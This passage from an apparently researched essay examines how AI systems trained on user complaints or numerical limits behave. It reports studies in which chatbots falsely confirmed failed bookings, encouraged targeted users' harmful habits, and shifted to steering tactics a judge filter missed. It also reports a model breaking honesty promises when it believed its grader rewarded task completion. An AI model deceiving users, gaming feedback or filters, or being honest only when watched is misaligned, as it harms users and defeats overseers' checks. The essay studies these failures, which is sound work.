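Suppose the overseer acts only when more than 5% of users complain. If *v* is 1, the best *n* is 0.22, where exactly 5% complain. If *v* is 0.1, the system can raise *n* to 0.4 before complaints reach 5%. If the overseer instead acts only when more than 10% complain, a system with *v* = 0.1 can neglect everyone completely without triggering a response. A step also gives a system no credit for reducing complaints from 4% to 1%, or from 30% to 10%, whereas under a slope every complaint it avoids raises the score.

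Audits can have the same weakness. If auditors passed every case with neglect below 0.3 and failed the rest, a large enough penalty would bring the silent users' *n* down from 1 to 0.3, and it would stay there. The graded penalty of 50*n* brings it to zero.

### Qualities that nobody measures or sees

The example treats quality as a single number, but complaints reflect some aspects of quality much better than others. A user notices at once if a chatbot is rude but may never find out that it didn't check a source.

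Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modeled this problem in a worker who divides her effort among several tasks. If her bonus depends on a task that is easy to measure, she takes effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time on anything the test leaves out. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on others that compete with it for her time. The model can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good, objective measures of output and the worker responds strongly to bonuses.

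By the same argument, a heavier penalty on complaints may make hidden quality worse. If a chatbot has a fixed computing budget, stronger pressure to avoid complaints may move effort from checking facts to polishing the tone. This follows only if the two tasks compete. When the same work improves both visible and hidden quality, so does a heavier penalty. For example, running the code prevents crashes that the user would see as well as bugs she wouldn't.

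A fixed wage works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because the worker still puts in some effort without a bonus. The equivalent for the system in the example is less obvious. If the developer removed the complaint penalty but still rewarded savings, the best *n* would be 1, so the developer would have to stop rewarding savings too. The system would then have no incentive to either neglect people or serve them well, and its behavior would depend on whatever else it had learned.

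*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general result for AI systems. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, such as the accuracy, speed and courtesy of a service, but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes share limited resources, so once the resources run out, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

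The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles down, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its minimum. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes. That would improve its score, so it couldn't have been at its best yet. This is the complementary slackness argument again, with the minimum as the limit.

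Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and values their sum. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. If none can go below zero, the best allocation is 5 for each, or 20 in total. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement quality would raise those two to about 7.1 each and leave the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the designer benefits at first, because the system improves the two things it measures while the other two are still fairly high. Then the total levels off and falls. An early trial of such a system might therefore look like a success.

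Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their first theorem isn't surprising and that the outcome it describes might not even be bad, because a person may not care much whether an attribute sits at its minimum. Their second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Roughly, if gains in some attributes can't make up for an unlimited loss in another, and the omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level.

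A complaint signal does measure quality, but only the part that somebody notices and reports, so it isn't quite an objective with a missing attribute. In the worked example, *n* for the complainers goes to 0.2, because their complaints set a limit, and *n* for identifiable silent users goes to its worst value, because the objective doesn't include them. The theorem's strong conclusion also depends on resources being scarce. If a chatbot can serve a silent user well without using extra resources, neglecting that user does nothing to improve its results on the objective.

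One response is to optimize less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimization to reduce the risk from a wrong objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine another response, in which the person changes the objective at regular intervals as she sees which attributes have suffered. They show that, in theory, this can make her better off. But she has to see the damage, and a developer who relies on complaints can't see damage to attributes that nobody complains about.

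Lang and colleagues studied raters with this kind of blind spot. They describe deceptive inflation, in which a model makes its work look better than it is. The example allows a simple version of this. Let *v* be 1, and suppose hiding all its neglect lowers the system's score by 0.1 per user. The system can then neglect everyone completely, draw no complaints and score 0.9, compared with 0.2 for service at the threshold. Hiding gives the higher score whenever the deduction is below 0.8.

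Their other result, wasteful effort to make a good impression, also applies here. Suppose a reassuring summary at the end of each task raises every user's threshold by 0.1 without improving the work. Since the shadow price is 1, the system gains 0.1 per user, so the summary is worthwhile if producing it lowers the system's payoff by less than that. A system held at a complaint threshold therefore has a reason to raise the threshold as well as to improve the service.

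Lang and colleagues also asked whether a developer could correct for the rater's partial view. A developer that knows what the rater believes after seeing any given part of the work can reason backward from her ratings to the quality that would explain them. Sometimes this recovers the true quality. In other cases several accounts of quality fit the same ratings, and more feedback of the same kind can't show which is right. In the example, the silent 90% give no feedback whether *n* is 0 or 1, so the developer can't infer *n* from their silence. In small proof-of-concept experiments, taking the partial view into account improved the results. Lang and colleagues also prove a robustness result that gives some hope for a developer whose picture of the rater's beliefs is imperfect.

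### How far a trained network behaves like the optimizer

The optimizer in these models compares every possible level of neglect and picks the best. Training instead changes a network in many small steps, starting from its existing behavior, and can stop at a different level.

In the example with *v* = 0.1, the best *n* is 1, but a system that starts with good service and makes only small changes will stop at 0.2. As *n* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the score falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and it doesn't return to 0.2 until *n* reaches 0.7. The system could therefore improve its score only by moving past 0.7 in a single step. With *v* = 1, a system that starts at *n* = 0.7 already annoys everyone, so a little more neglect increases savings without adding complaints. Small steps take it to 1, even though the best *n* is 0.2. Where a network ends up may therefore depend on how good its service was before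 the complaint penalty began.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for the steps themselves. A trait, in their sense, is any property that an observer can score, such as how much a response flatters the user. After one training step, for a trait visible in the response itself,

change in average trait = covariance of (relative change in a response's probability) and (its trait score).

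A trait becomes more common if the responses that training favors tend to have more of it. Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe how a trait spreads under natural selection.

Suppose half of a chatbot's responses have neglect of 0.1 and half have 0.2. Neither kind draws complaints, but the second takes less effort to produce, so a training step raises its share from 50% to 55%, and average neglect rises from 0.15 to 0.155. If training continues and some responses go past 0.2, those draw complaints, training makes them less likely, and the average stops rising. This can happen even if the network has no concept of a complaint threshold.

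The equation also shows that training can't directly reinforce a trait the model never displays. Soubki and colleagues trained a simple simulated policy with 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts. Traits associated with higher reward increased, traits associated with lower reward decreased, and a trait that no action displayed stayed the same. So a chatbot that never takes a particular shortcut won't learn it directly from complaint data, even if taking it would increase its reward, because training has no examples to reinforce.

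They then tested the equation on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt included a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely matched this change.

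An ideal optimizer that could do the arithmetic would have ignored the suggestions, because that would earn full reward. The small model may not have been able to do the arithmetic, and it learned a habit that earned reward often enough. A chatbot might similarly learn a habit that happens to coincide with few complaints, such as ending every task with a confident summary, without finding the level of neglect that would score best.

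Rare complaints make the target even harder to find. Suppose a batch of training data contains 50 users past their thresholds, and each complains with a probability of 1%. About 60% of such batches contain no complaints. The benefit of neglect pushes the network in the same direction in every batch, while the penalty arrives irregularly. The two should average out over a long run, but developers stop training long before every average has settled.

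*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), led by researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a similar framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. For complaint training, a method like this could in principle distinguish neglect that spreads because it saves money from neglect that spreads because users don't notice it. Theories about the best possible score can't make that distinction because they describe only where training ends up.

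Neither framework assumes that a model thinks about its reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, where it reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on that. In one of Meinke's examples, a boat in a racing game learned to go in circles to collect points, although it had no concept of a reward. In another, a model that could cheat on a coding task refrains only because it expects a grader to catch it.

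Reward-seeking would bring a network closer to the optimizer in the example. A model that reasoned about complaints could guess where the threshold lies without crossing it, and could look for signs that a particular user never complains. The evidence that training produces such models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave models synthetic documents that described a grader and another party, such as users, as having opposite preferences, for example about code style. In a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, later versions followed the grader's preferences more often on several tasks. They also broke promises to be honest when they believed the grader cared more about finishing the task. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger vigji, tried to replicate the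 effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

The variety of training tasks may explain some of the difference between models. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that presents a toy model, points out that a network could, in the extreme case, memorize a good action for every training task and never think about reward. Reasoning about reward has an advantage if it transfers between tasks better than task-specific skills do, and this advantage grows with the number of different tasks. The post calls its assumptions unrealistic in several respects. If the idea is right, though, a chatbot trained on complaints about one narrow product would more likely learn fixed habits, while one trained on feedback about many products might learn to work out what each group of users will complain about.

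The worked example also lets the system choose its neglect of silent users separately from its neglect of complainers. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model of an agent whose training in some situations changes its general bias, and therefore its behavior in situations where it wasn't trained. In this model it is often best to over-correct, teaching the agent to go further than the ideal in the trained situations so that its bias shifts enough elsewhere. Similarly, punishing neglect of the 10% who complain could make a chatbot more careful with the other 90%, even if it could tell the two groups apart. But Gao and Wolitzky find that the value of this spillover vanishes if the agent can develop any bias at all, since it may then learn to be careful only where it was trained. Experiments with agents trained under cost limits can help show which case is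 closer to how networks behave.

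## Controlled experiments: what models learn from user feedback and from fixed limits

Theory doesn't settle whether a network trained on complaints would learn the level of neglect that scores best or some cruder behavior. Some experiments train language models on user feedback and examine what they learn to do. Others set a numerical limit on something undesirable, such as the share of harmful answers, and measure where it ends up.

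### Training on simulated votes

In 2024, Williams and colleagues ran the fullest early experiment on training with user votes. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and trained it further on votes from simulated users.

The conversations began from about 128,000 machine-written situations in four settings. In the booking setting, a user wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. In the therapy setting, users want encouragement for habits such as gambling, drinking or theft. In the advice setting, users are unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the politics setting, users reveal an opinion and ask what the chatbot thinks.

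After each round of conversations, a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini took this role in the advice setting, where the smaller model played the user unrealistically. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot only on these conversations and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

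The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues designed for single good-or-bad labels. For each labeled response, KTO calculates

*r* = log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under a reference copy of the model).

A positive *r* means that training has made the response more likely. KTO compares *r* with a reference point *z*, an estimate of how far the new model has moved on average. Training then tries to raise

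σ(β(*r* − *z*)) for a good response, and σ(β(*z* − *r*)) for a bad one,

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and β sets its steepness. Good responses therefore become more likely and bad ones less likely, with smaller gains once a response is far from the reference point. The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

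These votes had no fixed complaint threshold. The bottom sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-down however good they were, so no level of service could stop the negative votes. The chatbot also gained nothing by giving worse service. The basic experiment can therefore show whether a model learns to placate users, but not whether it would let quality fall until people were about to complain.

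The chatbot learned to placate users within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, it learned three ways to avoid mentioning the error: falsely confirming the booking, casting doubt on the plan (for example, by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather), and asking for more details as if nothing had happened. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and told her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice.

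In the advice setting, the chatbot left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and more users went on to make those choices. In the politics setting, it had flattered users' opinions from the start, and training made this worse.

### Harm aimed at a few users

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore had most of the simulated therapy users give sensible ratings and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot could see notes about each user, which described the minority as gullible or overly dependent on it. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

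The chatbot could also learn whom to target from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users rewarded harm, the only difference in the notes was that those users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users when the notes mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart from a further turn of conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm and 20% of those with users who didn't.

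The worked example in the theory of complaint penalties assumed that a system might tell complainers from silent users. These results make that more plausible, because they show that a small model can pick up an arbitrary clue about how people will rate a conversation and treat them differently. But the simulator rated every conversation, so the experiment had no silent users. The chatbot singled out people whose ratings rewarded harm, which is different from neglecting people who never give feedback.

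Standard tests showed little of this. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. One checked whether the model changed its answer to a quiz question after the user suggested one, and the other whether it praised a poem or an argument more when the user liked it. They also tested for toxic language. Scores often barely changed, and the model trained with 2% harmful voters scored no differently from the original. The tests didn't contain the clues that set off the harmful behavior.

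However, the learned behavior spread to other tasks, and the tests did not detect it. A model trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings.

Mixing in ordinary safety training made the harm harder to detect, because it improved the test scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. This was true even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

### When a judge filters the training data

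Williams and colleagues then tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the chatbot's training data. They compared four versions of the filter. The first used a general prompt about harm, and the second used a written set of principles. The third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The fourth used the general prompt but added the rejected conversations to the thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them.

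Filtering often reduced harm, though no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. Users could still finish the conversation satisfied without hearing about the error, and this behavior was harder for the judge to recognize than a false confirmation.

This resembles settling below a threshold. The chatbot earned reward by pleasing users, the filter ruled out some ways of doing so, and the chatbot shifted to a way the filter allowed. The filter that cut conversations off at 2 out of 5 had an explicit threshold. Unlike training on votes alone, the filtered training both rewarded bad behavior and limited how bad it could look.

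But the booking result has simpler explanations. Steering was one of the three tactics the chatbot had learned without any filter. Once the filter removed examples of lying, steering could have become more common just because it was still in the data and still earned good ratings. This wouldn't require the chatbot to find the filter's boundary or move toward it.

The set-up may also have encouraged steering, because the booking tool's error message included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error. A chatbot that discouraged the user from booking was partly following this instruction, so the same training might produce less steering without it.

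The judge had access to the hidden tool calls, and its prompt stated that the user couldn't see them and that concealing an error was an example of deception. Bad behavior was still common in the booking conversations it let through. The chatbot may have learned harmful behavior that the judge failed to detect, rather than settling at a level of harm that the cutoff allowed. A stricter cutoff would help in the second case but might do little in the first.

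Results from the therapy and politics settings are evidence against the idea that models learn to stay just below a threshold. The filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot learned from borderline examples that passed and began to write replies more harmful than those examples. It did so consistently, and the filter then rejected many of the replies. If the chatbot had settled just below the cutoff, the filter would have rejected few of its conversations.

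One likely reason is that discarding a conversation doesn't penalize it. Cursor's Composer had a similar problem when its developers discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Adding rejected conversations to the thumbs-down set does penalize them, but it didn't clearly work better than the other filters.

A direct test would vary the cutoff and check whether the amount of harm changed with it. Comparing the four filters can't show this, because they differed mainly in their instructions and in what happened to rejected conversations.

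### How far the simulation carries

The harmful behavior isn't limited to one model or training method. Williams and colleagues found it in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, up to 27 billion parameters, and in early trials with a training method that used only the best conversations.

The simulated users are a bigger limitation. The same small model played both the chatbot and most of the users, so the votes reflect one model's idea of what people like. The booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting enjoyed their harmful choices. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is unrealistic. They were testing whether manipulation can emerge, not how often it happens in real products.

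The conversations were also short, with only one or two chatbot turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer contact makes manipulation worse. In a longer exchange, a user might discover that her flight didn't exist and give the chatbot a low rating. She might also give the chatbot more clues about what she would overlook.

Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback from real people led models to mislead annotators about whether factual and coding answers were correct. Annotators are probably harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answers.

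### Feedback from real conversations

Real feedback is also noisy. Liu and colleagues tested it on two public collections of chatbot conversations. From each they took 1,000 exchanges in which an automatic classifier had found a user criticizing an answer. A stronger model then wrote two new answers to each request, one after seeing the criticism and one from scratch.

The criticism did not reliably improve answers. In one of the collections, an automatic scorer that could see the criticism preferred the answer based on it to a fresh attempt 48% of the time, so the two were about equally good. When the scorer couldn't see the criticism, it preferred the answer based on it only 19% of the time. Training on the content of criticism improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. Liu and colleagues also found that the simpler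 approach of training toward praised answers and away from criticized ones can make a model worse.

If quality falls after training on complaints, the model may have learned to exploit what users overlook, or it may just have learned from bad labels. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether quality fell more where users couldn't see the difference.

In the conversations Liu and colleagues sampled, users mostly complained about poor answers, whereas Prendergast's argument would suggest that they mostly complain about refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group sampled, and the share was about the same whether users had praised the answer, criticized it or done neither. That doesn't rule out pressure to placate users who make dangerous requests, since such requests are a small part of ordinary use.

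Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the idea that feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had found that it helps models fix real faults, and they argue that earlier studies overlooked this because their automatic judges missed the fixes. To test this explanation, they showed a model pairs of answers, only one of which fixed a planted error, and asked it to choose the better one. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases when it could fix the error without help, and in 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

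Models therefore tend to be worse at judging the faults they can't fix. This suggests a limit to the kind of filter Williams and colleagues used, because a judge may miss some of the same faults as the model it supervises. But users wouldn't have caught the steering either, since their ratings rewarded it.

### Models that side with their grader

A model that understands how its work is graded could adapt to the grading, not just repeat habits that happened to win votes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tested o3 without safety training and measured how much the model's honesty depended on what it believed about its grader.

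In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for a coding task, so it can finish the task only by breaking the promise. Before the test, the researchers trained one copy of the model on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped.

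A late version of o3 broke its promise in 87% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test that tempted the model to falsify reports showed the same pattern, and the gap between the two conditions was again much larger in the late version.

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before that version had learned anything from the documents. Most of the change therefore came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty. This is good news if a developer can grade honesty reliably, but the good behavior may last only as long as the model believes somebody is checking.

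The size of the effect varied widely between models. The study also gave ordinary models and versions trained to cheat on coding tasks a harmless choice between two styles of code. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised the effect of the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the same effect rose only from 2 to 15 points.

An automated coding system graded the model in these experiments, and users were among the parties whose wishes competed with that grader. The study therefore didn't test how such a model would behave if users' complaints determined its grade. It does show that heavy reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts will earn reward.

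Williams and colleagues' small chatbots showed less sign of this. When they reasoned in writing before replying, they almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and seldom stated a harmful motive. Written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to what drives a model, but this pattern fits a learned habit at least as well as it fits a strategy for winning votes.

### Training under a numerical limit

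A model with a numerical limit provides a more direct test, because researchers can compare the final cost with the limit. The usual method rewards the model for doing a task but requires its average cost to stay under a set level. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this often works in practice. One part of the system predicts future reward, another predicts future cost, and a penalty weight controls the trade-off between them. After each step,

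new weight = old weight + step size × (measured cost − limit),

and the weight can't go below zero. As *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the weight rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once it complies, so that training can concentrate on the reward again. If lower cost means lower reward, this should bring the cost to the limit, for the reason given in the theory of optimization.

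In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing such methods. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that agents without a limit earned high rewards but broke the safety requirements. Methods with an adjustable penalty weight kept to the limits more consistently than Constrained Policy Optimization, which restricts each training update so that the agent stays close to the limit. That method has a theoretical guarantee, but practical versions rely on approximations and can exceed the limit.

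The survey also points out that a limit on average cost doesn't guarantee safety in any one case. So a system could meet a 1% complaint limit while treating a few people very badly.

Dai and colleagues brought the approach to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as maximizing helpfulness while keeping expected harmfulness below a chosen level. A later variant, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average harmfulness score of a batch of responses exceeds the limit. Below that limit, more harmfulness brings no penalty, much as poor service goes unpenalized when no one complains.

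*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence that a language model uses this freedom. Loosening the cost limit made the model more helpful and less harmless, as theory predicts, but this doesn't establish that the cost stopped exactly at the limit.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to handle requests that combine text and images. He set several limits on how often the model helped with harmful requests and measured the final rate under each. A scoring model estimated this rate during training. Afterwards, a separate judge checked the model on 1,037 new prompts, which were easier on average because Han had chosen difficult prompts for training.

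| Limit on harmful help | Estimated rate at end of training | Final penalty weight | Judged rate on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0 | 12.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 0 | 12.0% |
| 10% | 12% | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| 5% | 9% | 3.78 | 6.5% |

The estimated cost ended below the loosest limit and above the other two. Each figure comes from a single run. Over three runs with the 10% limit, the estimated cost averaged 10%. With the 5% limit, the penalty weight was still rising when training stopped after 80 steps. Han found that it settled in a longer run of 120 steps, so the overshoot in the table is partly due to ending training early.

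The 20% limit is the most interesting case for complaint training. The penalty weight rose at first, then returned to zero by step 53 because harm had fallen below the limit. Harm didn't climb back to 20% afterwards, but the basic reward already gave more harmful answers a lower score, so the model had nothing to gain by letting harm rise. A chatbot that saved computing power by neglecting users would have a reason to let harm rise to the limit.

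A faulty training set-up can also leave harm well above the limit. Han used a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its standard version also divides the scores by how widely they vary within the group. A heavier penalty on harm increases that variation in proportion, so the division cancels out the heavier penalty. In these runs, the penalty weight climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, while estimated harm stayed at 15–21% against a limit of 10%.

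### When the measurement understates the harm

A limit applies to measured harm, which may differ from actual harm. If *b* is the measured rate minus the true rate, Han shows that a model held at its limit ends with

true rate = limit − *b*.

If the scorer understates harm, *b* is negative and the true rate ends above the limit. If it understates harm by enough, the model appears to comply from the start, so the penalty weight drops to zero and the limit has no effect.

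Han tested this by cubing the scorer's probabilities, which lowers them (0.5 becomes 0.125) without changing which answers rank as more harmful. With a limit of 10%, the penalty switched off in all three runs. Judged harm on new prompts was about 12%, no lower than without a limit. When Han left the scores unchanged, it averaged 7.5%.

Complaints understate harm in a similar way. Suppose each person harmed complains with probability *v*. The measured rate is then *v* times the true rate, and a system held at a complaint limit ends with

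true rate = complaint limit ÷ *v*.

If complaints are limited to 1% of users and one in twenty harmed users complains, the system could harm 20% of users and still comply. If it would harm fewer than 20% without the limit, the limit has no effect. This calculation assumes that the reporting rate, *v*, is constant. A system that learned to hide its faults would lower *v* and could then harm more users while still complying.

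Han had an independent judge label a sample of training responses, then used the labels to correct the scorer's level. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to roughly one percentage point. In one corrected run, the judge found harmful help in 3.2% of the final training responses, well below the 10% limit. Here too, the basic reward favored less harm, so it did not push the model up toward 10%.

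### Limits on something the model can use

Harm didn't improve the score in Han's experiment, but more time and computing power can improve an agent's results. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents with budgets for steps, tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) or calls to other software. The agents used simulated office and household apps or moved around a simple grid world. At every turn, the prompt included the total budget and the amount remaining.

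Agents rewarded only for finishing the task often exceeded their stated budget, and they used similar amounts whatever the budget was. When exceeding the budget also lowered the reward, agents stayed within it much more often, and their use of steps and tokens generally rose with the budget, most clearly on hard tasks. The number of calls to other software changed little with the budget and depended more on the task's difficulty.

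This supports the prediction that agents use more of an allowance when doing so helps them, but it doesn't show that spending always expands to the limit. Agents spent less on easier tasks, and their success often leveled off at larger budgets. Lamb and colleagues report average spending, which can't show whether individual runs bunched just under the budget, and no method kept every run within budget.

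Agents behaved differently near the limit depending on the penalty for exceeding it. One reward gave nothing for any task that went over budget, and another subtracted a full point. Subtracting a point generally produced the best compliance, but its success rate within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method for each budget, compared with 3.3 for the milder penalty. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty may make agents hesitate near the limit. The theory of complaint thresholds predicts a similar safety margin for a system that can't control its quality exactly.

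Training also went better when agents could exceed the budget and lose reward for it than when the researchers stopped them at the limit. The average gap to the best method was 7.6 points with a hard stop and 3.3 points with the milder penalty. As with Composer's invalid tool calls, the agents had less to learn from when the training data left out their failures. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run each, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

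The agents could also adjust to step budgets not used in training. On the simulated apps, the better methods kept their advantage at budgets between and beyond the training budgets, and they also kept it at new budgets on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. A limit in the prompt can therefore change an agent's behavior without retraining. If a chatbot learned to use information about complaint limits in the same way, its service might get worse when an overseer became more tolerant, even if the model stayed the same.

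## Natural experiments: how police officers and polluting firms respond to complaints and limits

People may change their behavior when an overseer starts treating complaints differently. Within five years, Los Angeles made complaints much more dangerous to a police officer's career, then much less dangerous. Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, used these two changes to study how officers respond, nearly two decades after his theoretical work on officials who placate their clients.

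### Los Angeles changes its complaint rules twice

The first change followed a scandal in the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). By 1997 it was clear that an anti-gang squad in the Rampart area had broken the law. One officer had robbed a bank, and another had stolen three kilos of cocaine from an evidence room. In 1998 the LAPD adopted a rule that every complaint against an officer would trigger an internal investigation.

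Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000, and the department upheld about half of them. It fired 60 officers in 1998, after removing an average of 13 a year between 1992 and 1997. Innocent officers had reason to worry too, because the department wouldn't promote or transfer anyone with an open complaint, and the average investigation took almost nine months in 1999. In a survey that year, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

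A backlog of complaints led to the second change. In November 2002 an outside monitor warned that the backlog was overwhelming the complaint system. Five days later, the department announced that commanding officers could classify a complaint as "non-disciplinary," which ruled out any penalty. People continued to file more than 5,000 complaints a year, but the number the department upheld fell from 3,256 in the first half of 2002 to 916 in the first half of 2006.

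Arrests per reported crime fell 40% between 1998 and 2002 and were back at their 1998 level by 2006. Most of the fall came in 2000 or later. Prendergast thinks officers needed time to see how the slow new process was affecting their colleagues' careers. Officers called their response "drive and wave," meaning they drove past people instead of stopping them. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, quotes a review panel that heard from many officers that they now acted only on radio calls.

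The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices neighboring areas, didn't change its complaint rules, and its arrest rate varied by no more than 4% after 1998. Arrests also showed no comparable swing at the nine sheriff's stations surrounded by LAPD territory, or among other agencies working inside that territory, such as the FBI and the highway patrol. A regional change in crime is therefore unlikely to explain the LAPD's swing.

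The size of the effect depends on the measure. For serious crimes alone, arrests per crime fell 29%, then recovered about half of that loss. Prendergast also compared individual stations in the two departments. The LAPD's arrest rate fell by an average of 26% when rare and common crimes counted equally. When common crimes counted for more, it fell by only 12%, and no gap remained after 2002.

The effect of the 1998 rule is also hard to separate from that of the scandal, which could have made the public less willing to help the police. The 2002 change is better evidence because the department didn't publicize it. But at about the same time, the mayor replaced police chief Bernard Parks with Bill Bratton, according to the local news outlet LAist, and a new chief might have raised arrests in other ways.

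After 2002, officers also used force 35% more often per serious crime, while the sheriff's figures changed little until 2006. By Prendergast's yearly counts, street stops rose 49%, from about 587,000 in 2002 to an average of 875,000 a year in 2004–2006, though he gives the increase as 60% in one place and 70% in another. The strict rules had therefore probably restrained some abuse as well as some useful police work. The force data begin only in 2001, so they don't cover the change to strict rules.

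Homicides in LAPD territory rose 49% from 1998 to 2002 and then fell 35% by 2006. In the sheriff's territory they didn't change over the first period and rose slightly over the second. Prendergast concludes that the complaint rules probably affected homicides, partly because arrests per homicide fell from 1.08 to 0.67, a much larger drop than in arrests for other crimes. However, homicides had been falling faster in LAPD territory than in the sheriff's before 1998, so the sheriff's figures are an imperfect guide to what would have happened without the reform. He draws no conclusion about crime as a whole.

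### Suspects who object to force, victims who object to inaction

Prendergast argues that the reform gave more power to only one of two groups. Suspects can complain when an officer uses excessive force, while victims of crime can complain when he does nothing. The officer can stay away, police carefully or use force. Force makes an arrest more likely, and he likes making arrests.

A careful encounter can also get out of hand, or investigators may mistake it for abuse. Let *e* be the chance of this. Let *S* be the penalty an officer can expect when an encounter involves force or appears to, and *V* the penalty he can expect for staying away. Both depend on how likely the overseer is to investigate a complaint and how credible the complaint is. If engaging is worth *g* to the officer and force adds *h*, his payoffs are:

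- staying away: −*V*
- policing carefully: *g* − *eS*
- using force: *g* + *h* − (1 − *e*)*S*

As an illustration, suppose *g* is 1, *h* is 1.8 and *e* is 0.2, and victims have no influence, so *V* is 0.

| Penalty after suspects' complaints (*S*) | Staying away | Policing carefully | Using force | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | Force |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | Careful policing |
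| 10 | 0 | −1.0 | −5.2 | Staying away |

A moderate penalty makes the officer police carefully instead of using force, but a heavy one makes him withdraw. The overseer could keep the heavy penalty and still get careful policing by giving victims more power. If *V* rises to 2, the officer loses 2 by staying away and only 1 by policing carefully.

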